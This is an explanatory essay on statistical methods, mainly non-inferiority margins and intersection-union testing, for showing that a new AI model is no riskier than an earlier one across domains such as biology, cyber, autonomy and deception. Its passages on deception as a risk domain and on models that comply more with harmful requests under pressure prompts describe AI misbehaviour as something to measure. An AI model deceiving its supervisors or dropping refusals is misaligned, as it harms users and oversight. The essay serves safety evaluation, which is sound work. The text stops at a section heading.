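# Showing that a new AI model is no riskier in every domain: multiple risk endpoints and intersection-union testing

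## What it means for a new model to be no riskier in every domain

Companies that build large AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities and tendencies before they release it. They sort the tests into risk domains, which are kinds of harm that they assess separately. These include biological uplift (helping someone make a pathogen), cyber offence (breaking into computer systems), autonomy (pursuing long tasks without human direction) and deception (misleading the people who use or supervise the model). The developer then has to argue from the results that release is acceptable. Engineers call such a written argument, together with its evidence, a safety case. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that safety cases for AI often argue that a system is acceptable because it is no worse than some baseline.

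*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes absolute risk, the total amount, from marginal risk, the difference from a baseline. Absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little data. A difference between two models is easier to measure, which is the practical reason for comparing them. The baseline might be human performance, the state of the world in some earlier year, a competitor's model or the company's own previous model. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also gives comparison with an earlier model a formal role.

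A developer compares a candidate model, a new model awaiting a release decision, with a reference model, an earlier one that has already been accepted. The developer wants to claim that the candidate is no riskier than the reference in any domain. The models are compared in each domain on one measured quantity, the endpoint, and a higher value always means more risk. To make the claim testable, someone has to specify how large an increase in risk would count against it.

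### The margin and the burden of proof

Before seeing the results, the developer, or preferably a regulator, sets a margin, which is the largest tolerable increase in the endpoint. A candidate is non-inferior if the evidence shows, at a stated error rate, that it is worse than the reference by less than the margin, if it is worse at all. If the margin were zero, a candidate identical to the reference would be exactly on the line between acceptable and unacceptable, and would pass only 5% of the time at a common error rate.

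The method comes from drug trials. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for consultation, includes a category of "non-inferior safety", which means showing that a treatment does not bring an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction. The margin has to rest on a clinical judgement, not a statistical one, about what increase is acceptable. In the agency's view, if a trial of feasible size cannot exclude a difference that matters, the sponsor should admit this rather than choose a margin because the trial can meet it.

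A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default position that stands until the data count strongly enough against it. The p-value measures how strongly they do. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, defines it as the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In most research the null hypothesis is that two things do not differ. A non-inferiority test starts somewhere else. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the American drug regulator, takes as the null hypothesis that the new drug is inferior by the margin or more. (The guidance covers effectiveness and expressly leaves drug safety aside, but the logic carries over.) Write d for the candidate's true endpoint minus the reference's, and M for the margin. Then:

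- null hypothesis: d ≥ M, the candidate is worse by the margin or more;
- alternative hypothesis: d < M, the candidate is better, equal, or worse by less than the margin.

The default assumption is therefore that the candidate is unacceptable, and the developer has to provide the evidence to reject it. If the trials are too few or too noisy, the default remains. If the null hypothesis were "no difference", anyone who suspected the model was riskier would have to show it, and a developer who tested very little would probably pass.

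A false pass, or type I error, occurs when the test accepts a candidate that is actually worse by the margin or more. The error rate set in advance caps the probability of this mistake. A false fail, or type II error, occurs when the test rejects a candidate that is within the margin. Power is the probability that an acceptable candidate passes, or one minus the false-fail rate, and it rises with more trials. The error rate is one-sided because only an increase in risk counts against the candidate.

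In practice, the developer computes an upper confidence bound on the difference. The difference is estimated from a limited number of trials, and its standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true value. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimate gives the one-sided upper 95% bound, which the true difference will exceed in only about 5% of repeated experiments. If the bound is below the margin, the candidate is non-inferior. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* notes that checking the top of a two-sided 90% interval gives the same result, which is why 90% intervals appear in this work. Drug regulators are stricter and usually allow a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, for which the multiplier is 1.96.

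### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer puts a reference model and a candidate through 1,000 independent trials each in four domains. The endpoint is the hazard rate, the share of trials that end in a hazardous outcome. The margin is 3 percentage points in every domain, and the one-sided error rate is 5%.

| Domain | Reference | Candidate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
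| Biology | 20.0% | 18.0% | −2.0 |
| Cyber | 30.0% | 29.0% | −1.0 |
| Autonomy | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.0 |
| Deception | 5.0% | 6.5% | +1.5 |

The example assumes that the trials are independent. Krishnamachari warns against pseudoreplication, counting related observations as if they were independent, which can make an interval too narrow by more than a factor of ten. A thousand attempts at the same twenty tasks are not a thousand independent trials of deceptiveness in general. If the developer wants to draw conclusions about tasks beyond those twenty, the unit to count is the task, and the true uncertainty is probably much larger than the formula below would give.

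Deception is the only domain in which the candidate did worse, with 65 hazardous trials against 50. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.050 × 0.950 / 1,000 + 0.065 × 0.935 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0104,

or about 1.04 percentage points. The upper bound is 1.5 + 1.645 × 1.04, which comes to about +3.2 points. That is above the margin of 3, so the developer has not shown non-inferiority in deception. Equivalently, the p-value against the null hypothesis of a 3-point increase is about 0.075, and it needed to be below 0.05.

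The domain fails narrowly, since with 63 hazardous trials instead of 65 the bound would have been just under 3. Any cut-off produces cases like this, which is a good reason to publish the estimate and the bound along with the verdict. It is also a reason to set the margin beforehand, because evaluators who have already seen a bound of 3.2 must be strongly tempted to decide that 3.5 is tolerable.

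### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

The ordinary test on the same deception data uses "no difference" as the null hypothesis. The estimate is 1.44 standard errors from zero, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.15, well above the conventional 0.05. A developer could truthfully write that testing found no statistically significant difference in deception between the two models, and many readers would find that reassuring.

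An estimate of 1.5 points is midway between 0 and 3, so the data are as close to an increase of the full margin as to no increase. *Beyond “non-significant” results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that a non-significant result can occur either because there is no meaningful difference or because there is one and the study was too small or too noisy to detect it. The p-value alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

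The mistake is old and very common. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, Greene and colleagues examined 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, the claim of equivalence rested on a non-significant test for a difference, and only 23% of the reports used a suitable test with a boundary set in advance. About half of research papers and conference presentations still make this mistake, according to an account of the Tomek paper from the University of Oxford's Department of Physiology, Anatomy and Genetics.

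For a safety decision, the worst feature of the ordinary test is that it gives developers an incentive to test less, because fewer trials can make a new model look safer. Suppose the developer had run only 100 deception trials per model, with 5 hazardous outcomes for the reference and 12 for the candidate. The rate has more than doubled, but the p-value is above 0.07, so the result is reported as "no significant difference". The upper bound on the increase is over 13 percentage points, so a test based on that bound would not show that the candidate is no riskier.

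The two procedures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the deception rates stay at 5.0% and 6.5% but each model gets 4,000 trials, the standard error halves, the upper bound drops to about 2.4 points, and the candidate passes as non-inferior. The candidate is also significantly more deceptive than the reference on the ordinary test, with a p-value of about 0.004. Both results hold because the increase is real but smaller than the increase that someone decided to tolerate. The FDA's guidance includes examples of both patterns. In one, a drug has the same estimated effect as the comparator but fails because its interval is too wide. In the other, a drug is demonstrably worse but still meets the standard. Anyone who finds the second outcome unacceptable for deception is objecting to the size of the margin.

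A new model's estimated increase in risk can fall within the allowed margin even when the data don't demonstrate that the true increase does. For example, some language models divide their work among many subnetworks, called experts. Running fewer experts makes these models faster but sometimes makes them less likely to refuse harmful requests. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested a repair for this problem on 889 harmful requests, each inside a prompt urging the model not to refuse. The repaired versions of three models still complied more often than the originals, by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. All three estimates were within a 3-point margin, but only two of the models qualified as non-inferior at the one-sided 5% level.

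Whichever null hypothesis is chosen, if the deception tests are so poor that they catch hardly any models, the two hazard rates will agree and the bound will fall well below the margin. Such tests lack what drug regulators call assay sensitivity, the ability of a trial to detect a difference if one exists. Low sensitivity mostly hurts a sponsor trying to show that a drug is better, but it helps one trying to show non-inferiority. The FDA notes in its regulations that similar results can mean either that both drugs worked or that neither did. The European Medicines Agency prefers to check for sensitivity by adding a third arm of patients on placebo, where ethics permit. An AI developer could do something similar without the ethical concern by testing a third model already known to be more deceptive and confirming that the tests identify it.

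### Three claims that are easily confused

So far, "no riskier than the previous model" has meant that in each of the four domains, the candidate is worse than the reference by less than the margin. The intersection-union test is the procedure for deciding all four together, but the deception result already leaves the overall claim unproven, because the claim requires proof in every domain.

A developer might instead mean that the candidate is no worse on balance. This claim looks much stronger, because two of the four hazard rates fell, one held steady, and the unweighted average of all four went down. Williams and colleagues cite a principle from European transport regulation that translates as "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Read literally, "globally" suggests judging the system as a whole. There is a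 decent argument for judging AI models this way too. If harms in different domains can be put on one scale, total harm is what matters, and a rule that blocks a model over a small rise in deception might keep a more dangerous model in service. But there is no agreed way to weigh help with a pathogen against a lie to a supervisor, and the people harmed by an increase in one may not be those who benefit from a decrease in the other.

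The European Medicines Agency's draft addresses the same tension in drug trials by separating the choice of margin from the final decision. When regulators weigh benefits against risks, they may accept a modest loss of efficacy in return for a demonstrated gain elsewhere, such as lower toxicity. But the sponsor may not use an expected gain to justify a wider margin when planning the trial. Applied to AI, this rule would let a decision-maker release the candidate because of its biology and cyber results, despite its deception result, but the developer could not report that the candidate had passed on deception.

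The most ambitious claim about the candidate is Pareto dominance, which Krishnamachari defines as one option being at least as good as another on every metric and strictly better on at least one. Showing this requires everything that "no worse in every domain" requires, plus proof of an improvement. The example fails this added requirement too. The 2-point fall in biology is the largest change in the table, but its standard error is about 1.75 points, so chance could easily account for it.

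### The risk that comes with the reference model

All of these claims are relative to the reference model, so a candidate can meet them and still be about as risky as the reference. If the candidate's cyber rate is non-inferior to the reference's, the candidate still produces a hazardous outcome in about three trials out of ten. The comparison doesn't establish that the reference was safe enough, and Lee and colleagues note that AI systems are often compared with existing systems that nobody formally certified.

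Repeated comparisons make this worse. Suppose each accepted model becomes the reference for the next, and each is more deceptive than its predecessor by just under 3 points. After five releases, a hazard rate of 5% has risen to almost 20%, even though every model was truly within the margin. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a slippery slope on which progressively more dangerous models come to seem acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use different baselines, and that when baselines shift, absolute risk may rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. Keeping one fixed reference model across releases would stop the drift within a company. The developer would still need an absolute argument to justify the reference's own hazard rate, for example that safeguards around the model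 keep a 30% rate in cyber tests from turning into attacks.

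## The intersection-union test

A single pair of hypotheses can cover all the domains at once. Number the domains 1 to k, and give the true difference d and the margin M a subscript for the domain, since the margin may vary from one to another. Then:

- null hypothesis: dⱼ ≥ Mⱼ for at least one j, so the candidate is worse by the margin or more somewhere;
- alternative hypothesis: dⱼ < Mⱼ for every j, so the candidate is within the margin everywhere.

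The null hypothesis is a union of sets. It contains every candidate that is unacceptable in at least one domain, such as biology or cyber. The alternative is an intersection, containing only the candidates that are acceptable in every domain. A model that is safer in three domains but 3 points more deceptive belongs to the null hypothesis, as does a model that is riskier in every domain.

The procedure is to run the non-inferiority test in each domain separately, at the full error rate α (5% in the example), and to accept the candidate only if it passes every test. The statistician Roger Berger set this out for factory inspection in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980). He thought the method too simple to be new, but he could not find it in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control. It is called an "intersection-union test" because the results that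 pass are the intersection of the results that pass each separate test, and the null hypothesis is the union of the separate null hypotheses.

### Why the error rate stays at 5%

The intersection-union test runs four tests at 5% each and needs no correction for multiple testing. Anyone who has taken a statistics course will probably suspect a mistake, because four tests seem to give four chances of error, and the usual remedy is to make each test stricter. The proof takes three steps.

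1. Take any unacceptable candidate. By the definition of the null hypothesis, there is at least one domain in which its true increase is at or above the margin. Call that domain j. Nobody needs to know which one it is.
2. To pass overall, the candidate has to pass domain j and all the others. An event that requires passing j and more besides cannot be likelier than passing j alone.
3. The test in domain j is an ordinary non-inferiority test, so a candidate that is unacceptable in that domain passes it with probability at most α.

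In symbols, with Pᵢ for the event that the candidate passes the test in domain i:

P(P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₖ) ≤ P(Pⱼ) ≤ α.

This is Berger's first theorem. The argument doesn't depend on how the domains relate to one another, so the tests need not be independent. That matters for AI models, because a model that has become better at long tasks may well have become better at hacking too, and the results in the two domains would then tend to move together. Evaluators also don't have to model the joint behaviour of the endpoints. Berger's example was upholstery fabric, for which an American standard set nine requirements, including a breaking strength of 50 pounds, limits on shrinkage, and grades of resistance to fading. Some measurements were averages and others were proportions of samples that passed, and he expected some of them to be correlated. It was easy to test each requirement separately,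 but very hard to write down a realistic statistical model of all nine together.

Technology companies have since arrived at the same result for their own products. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe Spotify's rules for experiments that show a changed product to a random group of users. Spotify tests each "guardrail", a measure that must not deteriorate by more than a margin, for non-inferiority without correcting the error rate. Their published proof is slightly narrower than Berger's because it assumes that every guardrail's test has a pass probability of α at the same time. Berger's proof also holds when only one domain fails, which is the case a regulator should worry about.

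The theorem also allows the error rate to differ between domains. If a regulator set a 1% rate for biology and 5% elsewhere, a candidate that was unacceptable in biology would pass overall at most 1% of the time, whatever its results in the other domains.

But the cap holds only if each separate test keeps its own false-pass rate within it. If related trials made the true standard error in deception twice as large as the formula gives, a candidate exactly at the margin would pass that domain's test about one time in five. The cap for the whole procedure would then also rise to about one in five, because a candidate that is excellent in the other three domains would almost always pass their tests.

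The 5% is the chance that an unacceptable candidate passes. The share of passing candidates that are unacceptable can be quite different. If 20 of 100 candidates are unacceptable and pass 5% of the time, and the other 80 are acceptable and pass half the time, then on average 41 pass and one of them is unacceptable. If 80 of the 100 are unacceptable and the pass rates stay the same, on average 14 pass and four of them, or nearly 30%, are unacceptable.

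### The largest p-value decides

A candidate passes every test at level α exactly when its largest p-value is at or below α, so the largest p-value serves as the p-value for the overall claim. Hothorn and Kropf (2021), in *Closed testing procedures for treatment-versus-control comparisons and multiple correlated endpoints*, give this as the standard rule for co-primary endpoints, which are clinical trial endpoints that must all succeed for the trial to succeed.

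For the four domains of the example, with differences, standard errors and bounds in percentage points, the results are:

| Domain | Difference | Standard error | Upper bound | p-value | Passes at 0.05 | Passes at 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −2.0 | 1.75 | 0.9 | 0.002 | yes | yes |
| Cyber | −1.0 | 2.04 | 2.4 | 0.025 | yes | no |
| Autonomy | 0.0 | 1.34 | 2.2 | 0.013 | yes | no |
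| Deception | +1.5 | 1.04 | 3.2 | 0.075 | no | no |

The overall p-value is 0.075, and the candidate fails on deception. The candidate improved in cyber and held steady in autonomy, but cyber still has the larger p-value because its hazard rate, near 30%, varies more from sample to sample than autonomy's, which is near 10%.

The last column shows the results under the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. Cyber would fail even though its measured hazard rate is lower than the reference's. Autonomy, whose rate is identical to the reference's, would also fail, because its unrounded p-value is 0.0127. The candidate would go from failing one domain to failing three. The original procedure already caps the rate of false passes at 5%, and the correction lowers that cap to 1.25%. A regulator might want a cap of 1.25%, but it should choose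 that figure openly rather than get it as a side effect of having four domains.

The Bonferroni correction can also change the decision. If the candidate had produced 60 hazardous deception trials instead of 65, its deception p-value would have been about 0.025, and it would have passed all four tests at 5%. With the correction, it would still have failed in three domains.

Requiring success on every endpoint reduces a trial's power. *Simultaneous inference of correlated marginal tests using intersection-union or union-intersection test principle* (2021) simulates a trial with 20 patients per group and two weakly correlated endpoints, on both of which the drug truly worked. Each endpoint had a 70% to 75% chance of success on its own. Both succeeded in 53.5% of runs without a correction for multiple tests, and in 39.1% with one.

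### The worst case is one bad domain

The theorem guarantees a false-pass rate of at most 5%. How close the rate comes to 5% depends on the pattern of risk across the domains.

The worst case is a candidate that sits exactly at the margin in one domain and far inside it in all the others. Suppose the candidate is truly 3 points worse on deception, but so much safer on biology, cyber and autonomy that it is almost certain to pass those three tests. It then passes overall about as often as it passes the deception test, which is 5% of the time. If it had a 90% chance of passing each of the other three, and the domains were independent, its overall pass rate would be 0.05 × 0.9³, or about 3.6%.

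At the other extreme, suppose the candidate sits exactly at the margin in all four domains. To pass, it must be lucky in all four. If the domains are independent, the probability of this is 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. With two domains at the margin and two far inside it, the probability of passing is about 0.25%. Correlation raises these figures, because luck in one domain then tends to come with luck in another. With perfect correlation, the rate would be 5% even with all four domains at the margin.

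The simulations in *Simultaneous inference* follow this pattern. When the drug had no effect on either of two endpoints, both tests wrongly succeeded in 3.1% of simulated trials with a correlation of 0.9, 1.9% with a correlation of 0.7, and 0.1% with a correlation of 0.09. When the drug had no effect on one endpoint but a strong effect on the other, the rate was between 4.1% and 4.6% whatever the correlation. In one simulation with four highly correlated endpoints, three of which had real effects, the rate was 6.1%, which is above the cap. The ineffective endpoint's own test also succeeded in 6.1% of those trials, so the overall rate was no higher than that of the single test, as the proof requires.

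Berger proved that the cap is exact under mild conditions, meaning that no lower figure holds for every unacceptable candidate. The main condition is that a good enough product is almost certain to pass each test. One-sided limits, such as the ceiling in the AI comparison, usually satisfy it. A standard with both a floor and a ceiling may not, because a product in the middle of a narrow range can still fail fairly often, and the true cap may then be below 5%.

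Each test should stay at the 5% level, even though the overall false-pass rate is often far below 5%. If each test were run at 20%, the false-pass rate would be only 0.16% (0.2⁴) for a candidate at the margin in four independent domains, but 20% for a candidate with one bad domain. Bad domains are unlikely to always come in groups, because developers train models against the failings they already know about and may cause or miss a different one. A regulator who doesn't know the pattern in advance therefore has to guard against a single bad domain.

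### The union-intersection test

A union-intersection test is used for the opposite kind of claim from an intersection-union test. Its null hypothesis is an intersection (nothing has improved anywhere), and its alternative is a union (something has improved somewhere). The tester rejects the null if at least one of the separate tests succeeds.

The lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* show that the two-sided t test is an example. Its null hypothesis is that a mean equals some value, meaning it is neither above nor below that value. The tester runs one test in each direction and rejects the null hypothesis if either result is significant. Because either test can lead to rejection, a two-sided test at 5% usually allows only 2.5% for each direction.

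Here the worry about multiple chances is justified. Apply the one-success rule to the four non-inferiority tests, and take a candidate exactly at the margin in every domain. If the domains are independent, the probability that at least one test succeeds at an uncorrected 5% is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%.

With Bonferroni's 1.25% per test, it drops to 4.9%. Schultzberg and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of error that extra tests make more likely. Under the one-success rule, each extra test is another chance to wrongly reject the null hypothesis, whereas when all tests must succeed, each is another chance to fail to reject it, which raises the risk of a false fail.

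The two names are easy to confuse, even for people who know the subject. In the statistics blog post *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger corrected commenters who had referred to the "union-intersection method of R. Berger", saying that his method was the intersection-union one. He added that union-intersection tests, like most methods of combining tests, need individual error rates below α to keep the overall rate at α.

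Methods that pool p-values can go wrong in the same way. Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values together, gives a combined p-value of about 0.00005 for the four domains in the example if they are independent. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the candidate is unacceptable in all four domains. But rejecting that hypothesis shows only that the candidate is acceptable in at least one domain, and there was already little doubt about biology. The evidence on deception is no stronger than before.

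Some claims need both tests for improvement and tests for non-inferiority. Spotify releases a change if at least one success measure improves and every guardrail is non-inferior. With S success measures, Schultzberg and colleagues test each of them at α/S and each guardrail at the full α. An AI developer could use the same approach to show Pareto dominance, meaning that the new model is no worse in any domain and better in at least one. With four domains, each non-inferiority test would run at 5% and each test for improvement at 1.25%.

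### When the correction returns

A developer whose candidate has failed overall will want to claim that the candidate was still non-inferior in the three domains it passed, which are biology, cyber and autonomy. This is a different claim from the one tested, and the proof does not cover it.

The developer is now making a separate claim for each domain that passed, and every domain where the new model's risk is truly unacceptable could produce a false claim. If m independent domains are exactly at the margin, the chance of at least one false claim, called the familywise error rate, is 1 − 0.95ᵐ. That is 5% for one such domain, 18.5% for four and about 40% for ten. Testing more domains can raise this rate, and a reader who sees only the domains that passed cannot tell how many were tested.

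If the candidate model passes overall, the developer may claim that it is no riskier in each individual domain without correcting for multiple testing. The intersection-union test allows either all of these claims or none, so a false claim can occur only if the overall pass is false. Hothorn and Kropf consider this all-or-nothing verdict a disadvantage, because a failed trial supports no statement about individual endpoints.

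Whether that is a real drawback depends on what happens after a failure. Lehmann (1952), in *Testing Multiparameter Hypotheses*, considered a batch of goods with limits on both major and minor defects. The reason for a rejection is irrelevant if the factory screens every rejected batch completely, but a single verdict is not enough if it treats batches with major defects differently from those with minor defects. Similarly, a developer who withholds any model that fails needs only one verdict. A developer who would retrain a deceptive model, but release a model with a cyber problem to a restricted group of customers, needs a reliable result for each domain.

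The simplest way to get them is Bonferroni, which in the example would support a claim only for biology. Holm's method is less conservative. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and finally 0.05, and stops at the first failure. Biology, autonomy and cyber would all pass, though cyber only barely (0.0249 against 0.025), and deception would still fail. Schultzberg and colleagues prefer Bonferroni at Spotify because the confidence intervals that go with Holm's method are harder to compute and explain.

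Hsu and Berger (1998), in *Stepwise Confidence Intervals without Multiplicity Adjustment for Dose Response and Toxicity Studies*, point out that separate inferences need no correction if the tester sets their order beforehand and stops at the first failure. To make any false claim, the developer would have to get past the first unacceptable domain in the list, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. In the example, the developer could claim the first three domains at the full 5% level if the order were biology, cyber, autonomy, deception, but could claim none if deception came first. The developer therefore has to record the order before the results are in.

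Researchers who compare language models by domain correct for multiple testing when they make separate claims. Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher Random Walk*, study which of two models' answers people prefer, and warn that one overall score can hide that a model is strong in medicine and weaker in quantitative subjects. They control the familywise error rate when they test several pairs of models across several domains, which is right because they want to find out where each model is better. The same correction would be a mistake in a release rule that already requires success in every domain.

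### Could strong results elsewhere excuse a weak one?

The intersection-union test seems to ignore useful information, because the candidate's excellent biology result does not help it pass on deception. One might hope for a rule that lets three strong results make up for a marginal fourth while still limiting the chance of a false pass to 5%.

Lehmann had already ruled this out for any monotone rule. A rule is monotone if, whenever it passes one set of results, it also passes any set with equal or lower measured risk in every domain. A safety rule without this property is hard to defend, since it would sometimes reject a model for having lower measured risk.

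No monotone rule with the same 5% cap can have greater power than the intersection-union test. Suppose a monotone rule accepts a deception p-value of 0.075 if the other three results are good enough. A candidate could be exactly at the margin in deception, but so safe elsewhere that its other results are practically certain to be good enough. The rule would accept this candidate whenever its deception p-value was 0.075 or less, which happens 7.5% of the time and breaks the cap. A monotone rule that respects the cap therefore cannot accept a p-value above 0.05 in any domain, however good the rest are, so the intersection-union test accepts every result that such a rule accepts.

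Lehmann obtained this theorem as a side result. Most of his paper concerned the reverse problem, in which the null hypothesis is that every quantity is within its limit, and he derived the theorem by exchanging the two hypotheses. Leon Gleser named the intersection-union test in 1973. Berger, whose report became a journal article in 1982, described the method in terms of acceptance sampling, the inspection of samples to decide whether to accept a product. In those terms, the false-pass rate is the "consumer's risk" and the false-fail rate is the "producer's risk". By Lehmann's theorem, the test keeps the producer's risk as low as possible for a given consumer's risk.

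Medical statisticians adopted the same procedure as the "min test." Laska and Meisner (1989), in *Testing Whether an Identified Treatment Is Best*, used it to check whether one treatment is better than each of several others. It takes the smallest of the test statistics, which corresponds to the largest p-value when the tests share a common scale. Laska and Meisner found it optimal among monotone rules under mild conditions, whatever the correlations between the comparisons. By 1996 the method was used in trials of whether two versions of a drug are equivalent, which Berger and Hsu (1996) discuss in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*. Machine-learning researchers also use the maximum p-value when they tune a system to keep several error rates below set limits at once.

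The test is the best monotone rule, but it can still have very low power. An acceptable candidate that is only just inside the margin in four independent domains passes about six times in a million, while an unacceptable candidate that is exactly at the margin in deception and far safer elsewhere passes almost 5% of the time. A test is called biased if it can pass an unacceptable candidate more often than an acceptable one. Lehmann showed for his reverse problem, under fairly general conditions, that the only unbiased test ignores the data and decides at random, and the proof still holds when the hypotheses are swapped.

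## How often an equally safe model fails, and what it costs to prevent it

The intersection-union test caps false passes at 5% however many domains it covers, but it doesn't limit false fails, and each added domain gives an acceptable model another chance to fail by bad luck. *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints* (Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues, 2007) calls this "reverse multiplicity", because the usual worry about multiple tests is that they give extra chances to succeed by luck. The American drug industry's trade association, whose members pay for the larger trials the problem requires, sponsored the work.

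### Joint power

Joint power is the probability that an acceptable candidate passes the tests in all the domains. If chance errors in different domains are independent, joint power is the product

π₁ × π₂ × … × πₖ,

where πⱼ is the power in domain j. Researchers often plan for 80% power. With 80% in each domain, joint power is 64% for two domains, 41% for four and 11% for ten. To get a joint power of 80% from k domains, each one needs a power equal to the k-th root of 0.8.

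| Domains | Joint power with 80% in each | Power needed in each for 80% jointly | Trials per domain, relative to testing one domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 64% | 89.4% | 1.36 |
| 4 | 41% | 94.6% | 1.71 |
| 10 | 11% | 97.8% | 2.16 |

The last column, which assumes a 5% error rate, rises slowly. But every domain needs its own trials, so testing ten equally difficult domains takes nearly 22 times as many trials in total as testing one.

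Without independence, joint power can be even lower. It is lowest when false failures never coincide, so that a candidate fails on biology in one run and on cyber in another. The false-fail rates then add up, as *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from the European Medicines Agency (then EMEA), warns. Four domains with 80% power each could have a joint power of only 20%.

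Positive correlation between domains raises joint power, because chance failures in different domains then tend to occur in the same runs. Offen and colleagues calculate joint power for four endpoints with 80% power each. It is 41% with no correlation, 47% with a correlation of 0.2, 56% with 0.5 and 66% with 0.8. In their experience, correlations in real trials range from about 0.2 to 0.8. To reach 80% joint power, a trial with four endpoints needs 62% more patients than a trial with one if the endpoints are uncorrelated, and 32% more if their correlation is 0.8.

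AI evaluations probably get less of this help than drug trials do. In a drug trial, every patient contributes to every endpoint, so an unlucky draw of patients affects all the endpoints. A developer usually runs the cyber tasks and the deception tasks separately, so a lucky run on one doesn't affect the other. A model with stronger cyber skills may also be more autonomous, but that affects its true risk in each domain, and the true risks are fixed inputs to a power calculation. A fault common to all the tests, such as an automated grader that misreads some outputs, could still make the results correlated.

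Joint power can't exceed the power of the weakest test, however strongly the tests are correlated, because a candidate that passes every test has passed that one too. *Power and sample size for clinical trials when efficacy is required* (2005) makes this point about Alzheimer's trials. It adds that a trial sized for the endpoint that needs the largest sample is often still too small, especially when the endpoints need similar sample sizes.

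*Sample Size Calculation for Clinical Trials with Multiple Primary Endpoints* (Kolampally and Kohl, 2017) gives examples of both situations. In its Alzheimer's trial, the two endpoints have nearly equal effects, 0.47 and 0.48 standard deviations. The harder endpoint alone would need about 72 patients per group, while testing both needs 92 if they are uncorrelated and 82 if their correlation is 0.8. Adding an easy endpoint to a hard one can require almost no extra patients. In another example, with effects of 0.25 and 0.40 and a correlation of 0.8, the trial needs 252 patients per group, the same number as for the harder endpoint alone.

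### Testing a model against itself

Suppose the developer in the worked example submits a candidate that is identical to the reference, perhaps the same model under a new name. Its true difference is zero in every domain. If the hazard rate is p and each model gets n trials, the standard error of the measured difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n), and the candidate's power is

Φ(M / standard error − 1.645),

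where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table gives the result for 1,000 trials and a 3-point margin, and then the number of trials per model that would be enough.

| Domain | Power with 1,000 trials | Trials for 80% power in this domain alone | Trials for 80% joint power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 51% | 2,200 | 3,750 |
| Cyber | 43% | 2,890 | 4,930 |
| Autonomy | 72% | 1,240 | 2,110 |
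| Deception | 92% | 650 | 1,110 |

The product of the four powers is about 15%, so the reference model would fail a comparison with itself about 85% of the time. Even perfect correlation between the domains would raise joint power only to 43%, the power for cyber alone.

A candidate that is truly one point safer than the reference in every domain passes about 42% of the time. One that is a point riskier in every domain, though still well within the margin, passes about 2% of the time. A thousand trials per domain is far too few for this rule with these margins.

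The trial counts come from

n = (1.645 + z)² × 2p(1 − p) / M²,

where z is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.60 for 94.6%. Cyber needs about 4,900 trials per model, against about 2,900 if it were the only domain. It needs the most because its hazard rate is the closest to one half, where results vary most from sample to sample. Severity doesn't enter into the formula unless someone sets a tighter margin for the more severe harm. Halving a margin quadruples the number of trials.

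Each model needs about 11,900 trials in total, instead of the 4,000 in the original plan. Running about 3,500 trials in every domain would give the same joint power but take 14,000 trials. The 80% joint power applies only to a candidate that is exactly as risky as the reference. Under the 11,900-trial plan, a candidate that is one point riskier in every domain passes only about 22% of the time. If regulators consider such a candidate acceptable, they should plan for it, which raises the total to about 27,500 trials per model.

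A developer can run fewer trials per release by reusing the reference model's results. Half the variance in each comparison comes from the reference, and if the same reference is used for many releases, the developer can test it very thoroughly once. With an almost exact estimate for the reference, the candidate needs only about 2,500 cyber trials. This works only if the tests, tools and grading stay the same, and any remaining error in the reference's estimate will bias every later comparison for or against the candidate.

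### Rare harms

A rare harm needs a small margin, and a small margin requires many trials. If the reference produces a hazardous outcome once in 10,000 trials and the margin equals that rate, the test must show that the candidate's rate is less than twice the reference's. At the 94.6% power that a four-domain comparison needs, the formula gives about 211,000 trials per model, in which each model would produce about 21 hazardous outcomes. The expected number of outcomes hardly changes for rarer harms, so a harm ten times rarer needs about ten times as many trials.

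If a developer ran 1,000 trials per model anyway, the simple method used so far would fail badly. Most of the time neither model would produce a hazardous outcome, so the estimated difference, its estimated standard error and the upper bound would all be zero, which is inside the margin. A candidate whose true rate is double the reference's, which puts it exactly at the margin, would pass this way about 74% of the time. An evaluator needs a method that remains valid for small counts. With such a method, zero hazardous outcomes in 1,000 trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the candidate's rate, which is thirty times the reference's rate.

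Clinical trials can have the same difficulty with deaths. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) describes trials in which too few patients will die for the trial to detect an effect on survival. The sponsor may then test a more common event, such as cancer progression, as the primary endpoint and survival as a secondary endpoint. AI developers could likewise measure a more frequent step on the way to a rare harm, but the comparison then depends on an assumption about how often that step leads to the harm.

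### Paired tasks and repeated attempts at the same task

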